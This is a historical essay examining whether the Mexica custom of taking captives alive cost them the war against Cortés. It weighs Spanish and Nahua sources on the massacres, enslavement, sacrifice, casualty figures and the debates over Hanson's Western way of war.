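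Cuitláhuac's offer also counts against the broader claim that Mexica habits of tribute kept them from fighting to destroy an enemy, because he was using tribute relief to gain support for that kind of war. The offer was weak, though, because a subject city that accepted it would have to start paying tribute again after a year, whereas helping Cortés might free it from the Mexica for good.

The Mexica also looked for help outside the empire. According to Paredes Martínez (2023), in *The tarascan rivals of Tenochtitlan*, Moctezuma proposed an alliance to Michoacan after the Spaniards landed in 1519, but its rulers disliked and distrusted the Mexica and refused. The Mexica sent more envoys in 1520, when smallpox killed Michoacan's ruler. Seeking an alliance with an old enemy suggests that Mexica leaders could think beyond victory and tribute.

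### Tlaxcala's choice

After the failed pursuit, the Mexica could not attack the Spaniards without invading Tlaxcala, which they had been unable to conquer for sixty years. Tlaxcala itself could have ended the expedition in July 1520, and it had come close to doing so in September 1519. In *Xicotencatl*, Hassig explains Tlaxcala's decisions to spare the expedition mainly by its internal politics.

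Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king. The two most important were Ocotelolco, which had the main market, and Tizatlan, which controlled the army. Maxixcatl ruled Ocotelolco, while Tizatlan's old, blind king left most of his power to his son, the general Xicotencatl the Younger. Hassig thinks the two provinces were such close rivals that if one favoured a policy, the other was almost bound to oppose it.

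In September 1519 Xicotencatl was winning. Cortés was down to about 250 Spaniards, not all of them fit, and some ten horses, all wounded. But Tlaxcalan losses were also heavy, and the council saw that Spanish weapons would be useful for breaking up Mexica formations. It ordered Xicotencatl to stop. He refused several times, until Maxixcatl's general took his troops home and the men of Huexotzinco left too. According to Hassig, Xicotencatl kept fighting largely because winning would have raised his standing, while stopping would make him look like a failure.

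The council had the same argument again after the expulsion. Xicotencatl wanted to abandon the Spaniards and lost, but this time Tlaxcala demanded a larger share of the gains in return, along with lordship over Huexotzinco, Cholula and Tepeacac. So the Tlaxcalans also expected the war to end in the usual way, with new lords collecting tribute from the same cities.

Several writers report that the Mexica tried to win Xicotencatl over, and there is a story that they offered to share the empire with Tlaxcala. The evidence is late. Francisco de Aguilar, one of Cortés's soldiers, mentioned an approach almost forty years afterwards, and Díaz del Castillo described a plot even later. Cortés, who wrote earliest, mentions neither Xicotencatl's opposition nor hanging him in 1521, supposedly for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge, partly because other allies left the siege after a defeat without being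 punished. He suspects that Cortés and a Tlaxcalan rival wanted Xicotencatl out of the way.

Hassig also argues that Xicotencatl was not fighting for Indigenous people against Spaniards, since he took no known action against Cortés in the four months after Maxixcatl died of smallpox. This inaction is some evidence for Hassig's view, but Xicotencatl may have judged that it was too late, as Cortés had gained Texcoco as an ally by then. Hassig's account of the rivalry is more convincing than his account of Xicotencatl's motives. Whatever those motives were, the Mexica could offer little that Tlaxcala could trust. They had fought Tlaxcala for decades and their allies surrounded it, so an embassy with excellent terms might still have failed.

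### The Spaniards bargained too

The Spaniards were also ready to negotiate, so if that was a weakness in the Mexica, the Spaniards shared it. In an extract published as his *Letter to King Charles I*, Cortés says that he burned more than a hundred villages during the first war with Tlaxcala, and that the chiefs sent messengers the next day offering to become vassals. He seems to have regarded the burning and the talks as parts of one method.

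Cortés worked the same way in the autumn of 1520. At Izúcar his men and their allies drove out the defenders and burned about a hundred temples. He then sent two prisoners to invite the leading citizens home, promising to pardon them if they became loyal vassals. Their lord had fled with the Mexica, so Cortés presided over a debate about who should succeed him. The winner was a boy of about ten with a claim through the old ruling family, and four regents governed for him. People from a nearby mountain district asked for their absent lord's brother as ruler, and Cortés pardoned them too. He told the king that towns that submitted were treated kindly and those that did not were "every day destroyed".

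A Mexica commander would have recognised most of this. Cortés had even tried it inside the empire while he held Moctezuma hostage. He removed Cacama, the ruler of Texcoco, and ordered the province to obey another local lord, according to a passage reprinted in *Cortes Forces Moctezuma to Tell Mexicas to Obey King of Spain* (Fitch, 2004). Like the Mexica, the Spaniards wanted living subjects who would work and pay tribute.

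Bargaining hurt the Mexica in one clear case, when Moctezuma let armed strangers into his capital and they took him prisoner. But his mistake was to trust these particular men. The Tlaxcalans bargained with the same men and won the war alongside them, even though their expectations about how it would end were at least as wrong as the Mexica's. Hassig points out that they and the other allies did not foresee what Spanish rule would become.

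By the siege of 1521 the positions had reversed. Cortés wanted Tenochtitlan to surrender intact so that he could give it to the king, and he grew frustrated as he had to level it. The Mexica kept fighting long after the Spaniards thought them beaten. If their customs had taught them simply that losers pay tribute and carry on, they should have made terms. Clendinnen attributes their refusal to contempt for the Spaniards, whose behaviour seemed so treacherous that no agreement with them was worth having. Cortés promised Cuauhtémoc honour in defeat, then had him tortured to find out where the lost gold was, which suggests that the Mexica were right to distrust the Spaniards.

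## How the Spaniards fought and whether "annihilation" describes it

The capture argument depends on the old view, as Martin summarises it, that the Mexica fought to take prisoners and the Spaniards fought to kill. Some writers go further and call the Spanish campaign a war of annihilation. Cortés's readiness to bargain and his soldiers' demand for slaves both count against that description.

### Delbrück's two strategies

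Annihilation warfare aims to destroy the enemy's forces or power to resist, rather than to capture, exhaust or bargain with the enemy. The term owes much to the German military historian Hans Delbrück (1848–1929), who distinguished two kinds of strategy. A commander using a strategy of annihilation seeks out the enemy's main army and tries to destroy it in a decisive battle, as Napoleon did. A commander using a strategy of exhaustion may also fight battles, but relies just as much on occupying land, burning crops, blocking trade and besieging towns, until the enemy would rather make terms than go on. Delbrück's best-known example of this second strategy was Frederick the Great. Neither strategy requires wiping out a population.

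In ordinary English, though, "annihilation" does suggest that. The word can refer to soldiers trying to kill armed opponents, to a massacre meant to frighten other people into submission, or to an attempt to destroy a people. The capture argument is that a warrior who tries to seize a man is at a disadvantage against one who tries to kill him, so it depends only on the killing of armed opponents. A massacre of unarmed people may be a far worse act, but it is poor evidence about what happened when armed men fought each other.

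### Cholula and the festival of Toxcatl

In October 1519, on the march to Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards and their Tlaxcalan allies killed many people in Cholula, which had recently gone over to the Mexica. Cortés told the king that he had discovered a plot to ambush the Spaniards, and that more than 3,000 people died in two hours. López de Gómara, his chaplain, said over 6,000 died. Historians still argue about whether there was a plot.

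The Tlaxcalans later had the massacre painted in the Lienzo de Tlaxcala. *Beheadings and Massacres* (Navarrete 2008) describes a Spanish horseman with a lance riding over the mutilated bodies of unarmed people while Tlaxcalan warriors fight beside him. Navarrete thinks the horseman partly represents Saint James the Moor-slayer, the patron of Spain's wars against Muslims. Tlaxcala's leaders presented the Lienzo to the Spanish king when they were defending their privileges, so they evidently thought a share in the killing would count in their favour.

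Pedro de Alvarado, whom Cortés had left in command of the capital, carried out the massacre at the festival of Toxcatl in May 1520. He said afterwards that the Mexica had been about to attack him. Chroniclers' figures for the dead run from several hundred to several thousand. If Alvarado meant to frighten the city, he failed, because the killing set off the rising that drove the Spaniards out. Clendinnen thinks the massacre also settled that the Spaniards were enemies, because they had killed unarmed dancers in the sacred precinct.

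### The campaign around Tepeacac

After the expulsion, the Spaniards began to use terror regularly. Between August and December 1520, Cortés attacked Tepeacac and the towns around it, south-east of Tlaxcala, where Mexica garrisons threatened his road to the coast. Espino López reconstructs the campaign from at least eleven chronicles and from testimony at Cortés's *residencia*, the official inquiry into his conduct in office.

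The Spaniards and their allies killed perhaps 400 defenders at Zacatepec. At Acatzingo, according to the chronicler Francisco Cervantes de Salazar, Cortés had prisoners thrown from high buildings onto stones "to frighten the others". His men killed others with lances and pikes, and set dogs on some. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who took part in the campaign, testified that in two towns Cortés separated about 2,000 men from about 4,000 women and children, then had the men killed and the rest enslaved. Other testimony accuses one of his captains, Cristóbal de Olid, of doing the same with 400 fighting men.

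Many of these witnesses were Cortés's enemies and could use the inquiry to hurt him. But Francisco Flores, who defended him, described much the same purpose. Flores thought the punishments had been right because they pacified the country and frightened its people. Since Cortés's enemies and a defender agreed on his motive, there is little reason to doubt it.

The numbers are much less certain. Cortés admitted to about 500 dead in the raids around Tepeacac. Another witness said 3,000 died at Tepeacac alone, and people at the time spoke of 15,000 or 20,000 killed in the raids and as many enslaved. Espino López finds these last figures somewhat exaggerated and Cortés's too low, but nothing in the sources narrows the range much.

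The violence had the effect Cortés wanted. After he took Izúcar, eight or ten distant towns sent messengers to submit, pointing out that they had never killed a Christian. In April 1521 his men sacked Cuernavaca and burned part of it, and that evening twenty lords came to ask for pardon. Cortés wrote that people who surrendered late told him they had thought he would be less angry with them if they let him do some damage first. He may have invented this, but it would have made sense to anyone used to Mexica wars, in which a burned temple often came before talks about tribute.

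Some of the killing was not calculated in this way. Cortés reported that more than 6,000 men, women and children died at Iztapalapa early in 1521 because his allies, seeing victory, killed "right and left". He also wrote that so many Mexica died at Yacapichtla that a small river ran with blood for over an hour and his thirsty men could not drink from it. Díaz del Castillo, who like Cortés was not there, said the water was dirty for less time than it takes to say a Hail Mary.

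In Delbrück's terms, most of this was a strategy of exhaustion. Cortés spent about ten months destroying garrisons and detaching subject towns before he attacked Tenochtitlan. He tried to wipe out the garrisons he caught, and he claimed that nearly all of the five or six thousand warriors at Izúcar died. But he did not stake the war on one great battle with the main Mexica army, which would have been foolish with a few hundred Spaniards.

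The attack on Zultepec, a town east of Texcoco also known as Tecoaque, had a different motive, which appears to have been revenge. In 1520 the townspeople captured a convoy of several hundred Spaniards, Africans and Indigenous allies coming from the coast, including women and children, and sacrificed them over the following months. Early in 1521 Cortés sent Gonzalo de Sandoval to punish the town. INAH archaeologists reported in 2021 that many of the warriors had escaped, and that the attackers had killed women and children, whose skeletons lay along a main street. Most of the victims were people who had been unable to flee.

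### Whom the Spaniards took alive

The Spaniards also took many captives, and for them too captives were a reward. They had lost most of their gold in the flight from Tenochtitlan, and many were close to giving up. According to Cervantes de Salazar, Cortés quieted them by promising that they could do as they liked in the war of Tepeacac. He had a branding iron made with the letter G, for *guerra* (war), and his men branded prisoners' faces with it. One captain, Diego de Ordaz, brought back as many as 2,500 prisoners from Tecamachalco. Slaves sold for ten pesos each, after the royal officials took the king's fifth.

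Díaz del Castillo complained at length about how the captives were divided. Cortés took a fifth for himself as well, and his officers stole the most attractive women before the rest reached the sale. Public auctions did not stop this, so soldiers began hiding the women they had seized or passing them off as free servants from allied towns. Some of the women had been in the camp for months and knew which men were cruel, and they ran away before those men could buy them. The Mexica also had disputes over captives, since their law punished a warrior who claimed another man's captive.

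The Spaniards sometimes stopped killing because they wanted captives. Díaz del Castillo says that at Yacapichtla they stopped cutting people down once resistance ended, because they wanted to find "a good Indian woman" or some loot, and because killing defenceless people seemed cruel to them. Espino López doubts that cruelty troubled them, and thinks they wanted to stop their allies from prolonging a massacre that would leave them with fewer slaves, especially women.

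But the Spaniards rarely wanted grown men as slaves, as Díaz del Castillo says plainly. Men were hard to guard and put to work, so the Spaniards branded women and young people and left the men to the Tlaxcalans. A later chronicler, Antonio de Herrera, reports the opposite, that Cortés had the men sold and spared the women and children. Díaz del Castillo was there, however, and several witnesses at the inquiry agree with him about who was enslaved. They add that Cortés had many of the men killed.

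A Mexica warrior gained the most honour by capturing an able-bodied enemy fighter, the kind of prisoner a Spanish soldier had least use for. A Spaniard facing an armed man had no cloak or rank to gain by keeping him alive. This difference is the best evidence for the capture argument's claim about the Spaniards, but it is much narrower than the idea that one army captured and the other killed.

Rulers were an exception. The Spaniards seized Moctezuma and Cacama alive, and later Cuauhtémoc, whose capture ended the siege. Taking an important man alive was normal in European war, where captors could ransom him for a large sum or use him to bargain with his government.

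Espino López writes that in these campaigns the Spaniards usually handed some prisoners over to their allies, who sacrificed them. Several witnesses added that the Tlaxcalans ate the dead with Cortés's permission. Much of this testimony was hearsay, and Cervantes de Salazar's claim that there were more than 50,000 pots of human flesh in one night is absurd. Still, most of the men who fought the Mexica were Nahuas, who had the same reasons as the Mexica to take prisoners alive, so any contrast between capturing and killing can apply only to the small Spanish part of the army.

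### Notaries and the law of conquest

From 1513 the crown required Spanish commanders to read out the *Requerimiento* before they attacked. This legal text told Indigenous people to accept the authority of the Church and the Spanish monarchs. It threatened them with war, enslavement and the loss of their property if they refused, and declared that the resulting deaths would be their own fault. Spaniards often read it in Spanish to people who did not understand the language.

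Cortés similarly demanded that the people of Tepeacac expel the Mexica garrison, or he would make war "by fire and blood" and enslave his prisoners. He had a notary record this. He also justified the enslavement by accusing them of cannibalism, a justification that is hard to take seriously if the witnesses are even partly right about what he allowed the Tlaxcalans to do.

Andrés de Monjaraz, another witness at the inquiry, said that Cortés had attacked Texcoco, Tepeacac, Cholula, Oaxtepec and Cuernavaca *syn requerir*, without making the formal demand. For Tepeacac, this contradicts the notary's record. Monjaraz may have been lying, or Cortés may have cared more about having the document than about whether anyone in Tepeacac heard the demand. Either way, Cortés expected to be asked one day whether he had followed the rules, as he eventually was.

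These rules are better understood as terms of surrender, since they did little to protect people once fighting began. A town that submitted in time could usually keep its houses and temples, while one that fought risked losing them, along with its women and children. The rules gave the Spaniards a reason to spare people who gave in, but also an incentive to find resistance, since they could enslave only people who had resisted.

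Navarrete argues that Spanish rule could not rest on coercion alone and needed the cooperation of Indigenous elites. The Spaniards therefore tried to persuade these elites that the conquest was legitimate. They called the defeated rulers tyrants, accused their subjects of idolatry and human sacrifice, and claimed that God and the saints had fought on the Spanish side. On Navarrete's account, violence was one of the foundations of this claim to legitimacy. Justifying their rule would have been pointless if the Spaniards had aimed to get rid of the people they ruled.

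### The siege

More people died in the siege of Tenochtitlan than in all the earlier massacres together. López de Gómara put the Mexica dead at 100,000, and Cervantes de Salazar, who copied much of his information from López de Gómara, doubled that figure. Neither man could have known the true number. López de Gómara blamed hunger, salt water and disease among people who slept beside corpses. He added that the Spaniards never saw how many had died, because the Mexica kept the bodies in their houses.

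Cortés had caused much of this by cutting off the city's food and fresh water. In a passage of his third letter, excerpted in Fitch's *Spaniards Construct Catapult Battering Ram* (2004), he looks out from a tower and estimates that his forces hold seven-eighths of the city. His men have found gnawed roots and bark in the streets. He decides to stop fighting for some days and offer terms. So he knew people were starving and tried to use their hunger to get a surrender. This was a strategy of exhaustion in Delbrück's sense, continued until it had killed a large part of the population.

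Cortés had not originally planned the demolition. By Clendinnen's account, the resistance was so stubborn that the Spaniards had to clear the buildings before they could use their cannon and horses properly.

The worst killing came at the end. Cortés reported that on one day in August his side killed or captured more than 40,000 people, and that the Spaniards had more trouble restraining their allies than fighting the enemy. He called the allies' cruelty worse than any ever seen, and said his roughly 900 Spaniards could not control 150,000 allies. In another passage, reprinted in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Begs Mexicas to Surrender*, he says he told the allied captains to prevent the slaughter of people who were fleeing, but that more than 15,000 died that day anyway.

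Cortés had an obvious interest in blaming the Tlaxcalans, though they did have decades of war to avenge and greatly outnumbered his men. But the same passage undermines his excuse. He writes that when evening came and the Mexica had still not surrendered, he turned two cannon on them, and that they suffered more once the allies had "full license" to attack. He may have been unable to stop the killing altogether, but by his own account he also used it to press the Mexica to surrender.

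As the survivors left the city, the Spaniards took the prettier women and the young boys and branded them on the face or lip. They put the men to work building a Spanish city on the ruins. Clendinnen adds that the Spaniards had dogs tear apart priests, including the Keeper of the Black House in Tenochtitlan, and wise men from Texcoco who had come of their own accord with their painted books. These killings are the strongest evidence for an aim beyond victory. The Spaniards wanted the people's labour, but they were prepared to destroy the people's religion and those who knew most about it.

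### The rules that Clendinnen thinks the Spaniards broke

Clendinnen writes that the Mexica quickly learned that "the strangers had no notion of fighting fairly". She lists what they had heard about the Spaniards or saw for themselves:

- They attacked unarmed men without warning.
- They seized envoys who came into their camp and mutilated them.
- They rode into sleeping villages at dawn and killed people as they stumbled outside.
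- They used crossbows and cannon to kill from a distance.
- They ran from their opponents without shame.
- They starved warriors and non-combatants alike to make them surrender.

The Spaniards did most of these things. Cortés told the king that fifty Tlaxcalans had come to his camp and that he had cut off their hands because he believed they were spies. These acts may not all have broken rules that the Mexica followed. Mexica armies also used missiles, laid ambushes and carried out massacres, and other peoples in the region had killed envoys and starved their enemies.

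It is harder to find a Mexica parallel for the Toxcatl massacre, since the victims were the Spaniards' hosts and were dancing for a god. The complaint about killing from a distance also makes some sense if Clendinnen is thinking of the duel between equals, which she sees as the ideal of Mexica combat, because nobody could show courage when the killing was done by cannon. Her list is therefore more reliable as a record of what the Mexica despised than of what they never did themselves.

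### Hanson's Western way of war

The American classicist Victor Davis Hanson traces Spanish violence to a much older tradition. In *Carnage and Culture* (2001), he uses nine battles, from Salamis in 480 BC to the Tet offensive of 1968, to argue that Europeans and their descendants have shared a distinctive and unusually deadly way of fighting since ancient Greece. *Blink and You'll Miss it* (2016) lists the main features of this tradition as political freedom and open debate about strategy, better weapons from a capitalist economy, strict discipline, and a preference for massed heavy infantry in face-to-face battle. Publishers Weekly's piece on the book opens with a passage in which Hanson calls the tradition "so lethal precisely because it is so amoral". He thinks that ritual, religion and ethics have rarely restrained it.

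If Hanson is right, Cortés's men brought with them a 2,000-year-old habit of decisive slaughter, which would strongly support the capture argument. But the origin of this tradition complicates the contrast with Mexico. According to Time's *Why the West Wins*, Hanson traces it to Greek city-states that agreed to meet on a chosen battlefield and fight to a decision. Flower wars are also usually described as arranged battles on agreed ground.

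Hanson's chapter on Tenochtitlan is titled "Technology and the Wages of Reason", according to the contents list in Penguin Random House's *Carnage and Culture*, so he does not attribute the Spanish victory to slaughter alone. In a passage quoted by Thingfinder's *Cortés sought to explain the novelty that he neither feared nor worshiped* (2017), he writes that Moctezuma feared or worshipped what he could not explain, while Cortés tried to explain it. Clendinnen's evidence counts against this, because it shows Moctezuma trying to learn about the Spaniards. He sent painters to the coast to record their faces, ships, horses, dogs and cannon, and when the pictures showed that Cortés looked like one of his lords, he sent that lord to meet Cortés.

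More recently, Hanson's *Wars of Annihilation* (2025), an essay adapted from his 2024 book *The End of Everything*, groups Tenochtitlan with Thebes, Carthage and Constantinople as civilisations destroyed in war. Hanson argues that the Spaniards sought almost at once to obliterate Mexica religion, race and culture. But he also writes that Cortés expected nearly all the Mexica to end up as serfs, slaves or dead, and he allows for "gradations of obliteration". The Spaniards did destroy a state and much of a religion. Hanson's claim about race goes too far, because the Spaniards wanted serfs and ruled through Indigenous elites. Clendinnen finds that the survivors kept their sense of being a distinct people, and within a few decades Nahua writers and painters were working on the Florentine Codex.

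### Lynn's reply

The military historian John Lynn, a specialist in the wars of Louis XIV, wrote *Battle* (2003) partly to answer Hanson. Book and Sword's *Some thoughts on John Lynn's "Battle"* (2015) sets out his case that the supposed tradition has enormous gaps. Armies of free citizens are hard to find in Europe after Augustus, and armies dominated by infantry are hard to find in the later Middle Ages. Medieval commanders learned from Vegetius, a Roman writer whose advice was closer to Chinese subtlety than to a Greek charge. Decisive battle went out of fashion in the middle of the Roman Empire and came back only with Napoleon. There was also no single "Oriental" way of war to set against Europe's, since Indian and Chinese armies fought very differently.

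Another critique, History News Network's *Victor Davis Hanson*, finds a similar problem in one of Hanson's chapters. After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, the Romans avoided pitched battles with him in Italy for years and wore him down.

Lynn's account of medieval Europe fits Cortés's campaigns much better than Hanson's account of infantry battles does. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Lynn describes great raids across the countryside, full of murder, rape and pillage. Cortés's men did much the same around Tepeacac. Europeans also had their own form of arranged combat in the tournament, which the Publishers Weekly review of *Battle* mentions alongside the raiding. Societies in both France and the Valley of Mexico could admire formal contests between warriors and still burn villages.

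The Claremont reviewer grants that any line from Greek infantry to modern American soldiers is at least partly hidden, and leaves open whether a Western way of war exists. Lynn also points out that Huns, Mongols, Turks and Muslim armies often matched or beat Europeans. His case against an unbroken tradition is convincing, but it weakens the capture argument less, because that argument depends on the Spaniards of 1519 having been more ready to kill armed men than the Mexica were, not on their having learned this from the Greeks.

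Restall attributes the difference to circumstances, in a passage apparently from his book on myths of the conquest and copied in Coggle's *7 myths of the spanish conquest 3*. The Spaniards were far from home and had only their lives to lose, while Indigenous people could also lose their families and homes, so they were quicker to compromise. This helps explain why some towns surrendered to Cortés in 1520. It doesn't fit the Mexica in 1521 well, because they stood to lose everything and still refused to make terms.

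In Lynn's own model, every warlike culture has a way of talking about war that is in constant tension with how it fights. This tension can lead soldiers to drop their usual restraints against an enemy who does not share their conventions. *Battle* has no chapter on Mexico, but the idea fits the Spaniards well, since they thought they were fighting idolaters. It ought to apply to the Mexica too, but by Clendinnen's account they kept trying to take the Spaniards alive even after coming to think them too treacherous to negotiate with.

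## Whether taking captives cost the Mexica the war

In her account of the siege, Clendinnen makes the strongest claim for the importance of capture. She thinks the Mexica met most new challenges flexibly but "could not compromise" on taking enemies alive to present to the gods. She calls this "possibly decisive" because so few Spaniards led the attack. Time after time, she writes, the Mexica seized a Spaniard, his companions rescued him, and he fought again.

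If taking captives cost the Mexica the war, their warriors must have kept trying to take Spaniards alive, and enough Spaniards must have escaped as a result to affect the outcome. The main evidence is in Cortés's third letter to the king, Díaz del Castillo's history and Book 12 of the Florentine Codex. These accounts probably give captures too much attention, because Spanish soldiers liked to tell stories of narrow escapes and the Codex's Nahua informants were proud of the prisoners their side had taken.

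### The retreat of 1520 and the battle of Otumba

The Spaniards suffered their worst losses a year before the siege, when they fled Tenochtitlan at the end of June 1520. They left at midnight in a light rain, according to the Nahua account in Fitch's *Spaniards Flee Tenochtitlan* (2004). The Spaniards marched in front in close formation, and the Tlaxcalans covered the rear. They used a portable wooden bridge to cross several canals before the Mexica discovered them.

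War canoes from Tenochtitlan and Tlatelolco then closed in from both sides. In Lockhart's translation, the crews hurl barbed darts at the column and the Spaniards shoot back with crossbows and guns (*Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 24*). The crews were throwing these darts into a crowd at night, so they were not trying to take captives. At dawn the Mexica cleared the bodies of Spaniards, Tlaxcalans and other allies out of the canals and threw them into the reeds (Lockhart, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 25*).

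Some of the Mexica did try to seize people that night. Díaz del Castillo remembered striking with his sword at "those who tried to lay hands on us". Hassig's figure of more than 865 Spaniards lost by the time Cortés reached Tlaxcala may therefore include some prisoners, as well as men who died on the road. But the bodies in the canals show that many people died there, from weapons or drowning. The Mexica therefore did not follow any strict rule about taking Spaniards alive on the night when they did the most damage.

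A few days later the Mexica attacked the survivors at Otumba. Daniel, in *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* (1992), divides the battle into four phases:

1. The two armies made contact, and the Mexica tried to surround the much smaller Spanish force.
2. The Spanish infantry and their allies held the Mexica units in place, which exposed the units' flanks and rear.
3. Spanish horsemen in groups of five charged through the Mexica ranks again and again, aiming especially at the commanders.
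4. The Mexica broke and ran, and the Spaniards and their allies chased them.

Capture plays no part in this explanation. The accounts by Díaz del Castillo and Sahagún's informants that Daniel quotes describe horsemen spearing people and Mexica warriors dying in large numbers, but no Spaniards struggling free from warriors trying to capture them. The Mexica may have hoped to take prisoners once they had surrounded the Spaniards, as any army might, but they lost because cavalry broke up their formations before they could surround them.

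### Seizures before and during the siege

The best evidence for Clendinnen's view comes from Xochimilco, during the campaign around the lakes in spring 1521. Mexica warriors stopped a cavalry charge there and dragged Cortés from his horse, but Spanish infantry and Indigenous allies rescued him. The warriors had a very good chance to kill him, if that was all they wanted.

Díaz del Castillo had a similar escape on the causeway to Tlacopan during the siege. Alvarado's division had chased a retreating enemy across shallow water and walked into a trap. As the Spaniards fell back through a deeper gap, several Mexica got hold of him. He freed one arm, cut his way out and collapsed when he reached safety. The Mexica took five of his companions alive to Cuauhtémoc. Clendinnen has this kind of incident in mind, but Díaz del Castillo also suffered a serious arm wound, so his attackers were not taking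 much care to avoid injuring him.

But the Mexica were also killing Spaniards throughout these weeks. For the period between an ambush of two brigantines and the great Spanish defeat at the end of June, Díaz del Castillo gives numbers for seven groups of deaths, totaling 25. They include two captains in the ambush, six men killed while filling a gap in the causeway, four in an attack that Cortés led, and eight in a Mexica assault on Alvarado's position. Over the same period he reports only the five prisoners. He doesn't count every loss, and some of the 25 may have died resisting capture. Still, five reported deaths for every prisoner is evidence against the claim that the Mexica were unwilling to kill in battle.

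The Florentine Codex describes another group of captives. *Chapter 12 Spanish Raids into Besieged* (2009), a web copy of part of León-Portilla's *The Broken Spears*, gives their number as fifteen. In Lockhart's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 34*, the Mexica strip the captives of their weapons and clothes, take them to a temple and cut out their hearts while other Spaniards watch from the brigantines.

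### The defeat of 30 June 1521

The Mexica took the most Spanish captives on 30 June. Cortés had ordered all three of his divisions to fight their way simultaneously towards the market square of Tlatelolco. Díaz del Castillo says many of Cortés's soldiers opposed the plan because they feared that the Mexica would cut the causeways behind them.

This is roughly what happened to Cortés's own division. In his letter, excerpted in *Mexicas Inflict Casualties on the Spaniards* (Fitch, 2004), Cortés writes that the advance party crossed a breach ten or twelve paces wide, with water ten or twelve feet deep, on a loose filling of wood and reeds. When the Mexica counter-attacked, the fleeing men crowded into the water, and men in canoes came up the canal and took Spaniards alive. Cortés stood at the edge with twelve or fifteen men, pulling people out, until several Mexica moved in to seize him. He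 writes that a young soldier saved him and died doing it. Díaz del Castillo names the soldier as Cristóbal de Olea and says that several Mexica captains already had their hands on Cortés.

The capture argument fits this day well, but so does a simpler explanation. Nahua warriors normally took most of their captives after an enemy had broken and run. Here the enemy had already broken, and many of its men were up to their necks in water and had lost their weapons. Pulling such men into a canoe was easy, and a rule of killing at once may not have stopped many more from escaping.

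The Mexica also used lethal force when they needed to. One of Cortés's servants rode up and cleared a little space around Cortés until a lance thrown from a terrace hit the servant in the throat. The Mexica killed two of Sandoval's men as his division retreated. They pursued the Spaniards to their camps, so removing prisoners did not stop the attack.

The accounts disagree about how many men the Spaniards lost.

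| Account | Spaniards | Horses | Indigenous allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | 35 or 40 killed | no total | more than 1,000 killed |
| Díaz del Castillo | 60 lost, or 62 captured according to his chapter heading | 7 | more than 1,200 lost in the siege so far |
| Florentine Codex | 53 captured | 4 | "many" captured |

Cortés's figures come from the passage in Fitch's *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (2004). He had an obvious reason to understate the disaster, since he was explaining it to the king. He had also tried to hide it from his own men, and the messengers he sent to Alvarado's camp that day admitted to only 25 dead. The figure of 53 in Lockhart, in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 35*, has the advantage of coming from the side that had the bodies and could count the heads. It also falls between the two Spanish totals, so a loss of 50 to 60 seems likely.

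It is less clear how many of these men were alive when the Mexica carried them off. Cortés writes that they took Spaniards "both living and dead" to Tlatelolco. The Nahuatl text says that the Mexica captured 53, while Sahagún's Spanish version beside it says that 53 died in the battle. Cortés says that the Mexica killed his servant Cristóbal de Guzmán on the causeway, whereas Díaz del Castillo says that they kept him prisoner for eighteen days. The higher figures are therefore a maximum for the number of live captives, and some of the 53 may already have been dead when they were taken.

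### What the Mexica gained from their prisoners

The Mexica got a good deal of use out of their Spanish captives beyond satisfying the gods, so taking them alive was not purely a military disadvantage.

The Mexica began using the captives to frighten the enemy the same afternoon. They threw five heads in front of Alvarado's men, six at Sandoval's and three at Cortés's, and told each division that the others were dead. Some of the victims must have died in the fighting or within hours of capture. The Mexica then sacrificed captives on a high temple platform in view of Alvarado's men. Cortés thought they meant to terrify his captains, and Díaz del Castillo, who watched, was still horrified decades later.

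The order of the killings suggests that the captors placed special value on the Spaniards. According to Lockhart's translation, they lined up all the captives at a temple in Yacacolco and sacrificed the Spaniards first, then the Tlaxcalans and other allies. They put the Spaniards' heads on a rack facing east, above the horses' heads. In that version they did not display the allies' heads, although Sahagún's Spanish text says they did.

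Messengers also took the heads of horses around the provinces as proof of victory. Díaz del Castillo adds that Cuauhtémoc sent out the hands, feet and bearded faces of dead Spaniards and demanded that the towns return to his side. His priests announced that the gods had promised all the Spaniards would die within days.

This nearly worked. Díaz del Castillo says that the men of Tlaxcala, Huexotzinco, Cholula and Texcoco went home without telling Cortés, and that fewer than 200 stayed in the three camps. He attributes this to their heavy losses and their fear of the prophecy. The desertion may have been less complete than he remembered, because Cortés writes that many allies still joined the daily raids into the city. But if Díaz del Castillo's account is even partly true, the defeat and the display that followed threatened the siege more than another fifty deaths without a display would have.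 The allies began to return after about twelve days, once the date in the prophecy had passed and the Spaniards were still there.

Living prisoners also had at least one practical use. The Mexica had captured five crossbows and made some of their Spanish prisoners show them how to shoot, though Díaz del Castillo says the bolts did almost no harm.

Clendinnen also reports, in a separate article on the war, that the Mexica killed some Spaniards by beating in the backs of their heads, as they did with criminals. If so, this counts against her statement that they could not compromise, since they were willing to deny the gods a proper victim when they thought a man unworthy. But the killings are better evidence of contempt than of tactics. These men might still have been taken prisoner first, and their captors would have run the same risk of losing them while leading them away. This also cannot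 have been the general practice, because all three main accounts describe the Mexica cutting out Spaniards' hearts, in one case those of a large group in a formal order.

### How many more Spaniards would have died

The argument that capture let Spaniards survive depends on how many men the Mexica seized but failed to hold. The accounts described here name only two, Cortés, who escaped twice, and Díaz del Castillo. The 53 captives of 30 June do not support the argument, because they did not escape to fight again.

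Other men must have been seized and broken free. To allow for them roughly, we can start from the 68 captives whom the Mexica kept during the siege (the Florentine Codex gives 15 and 53) and assume that some number of men escaped for each one kept. The table shows how many more Spaniards would have died if the Mexica had killed the men who escaped instead of seizing them, and compares the result with the roughly 900 Spaniards Cortés had at the end of the siege.

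| Men who escaped for each captive kept | Extra deaths | Share of 900 Spaniards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two named men | 2 | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 | 68 | 8 per cent |
| 2 | 136 | 15 per cent |
| 5 | 340 | 38 per cent |

The outcome in the last row would have been a disaster and might have forced Cortés to lift the siege. But nothing in the accounts suggests that five men escaped for every one the Mexica kept. Spanish veterans had good reason to record rescues, since a soldier who saved a comrade could expect a reward from the crown. Even one or two escapes per captive seems like a high estimate.

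The calculation also overstates the capture argument, because it assumes that any warrior close enough to grab a Spaniard could have killed him. Many Spaniards wore helmets and some kind of armour, and their companions were trying to kill the attacker, so some of the men who escaped capture would also have survived an attempt to kill them.

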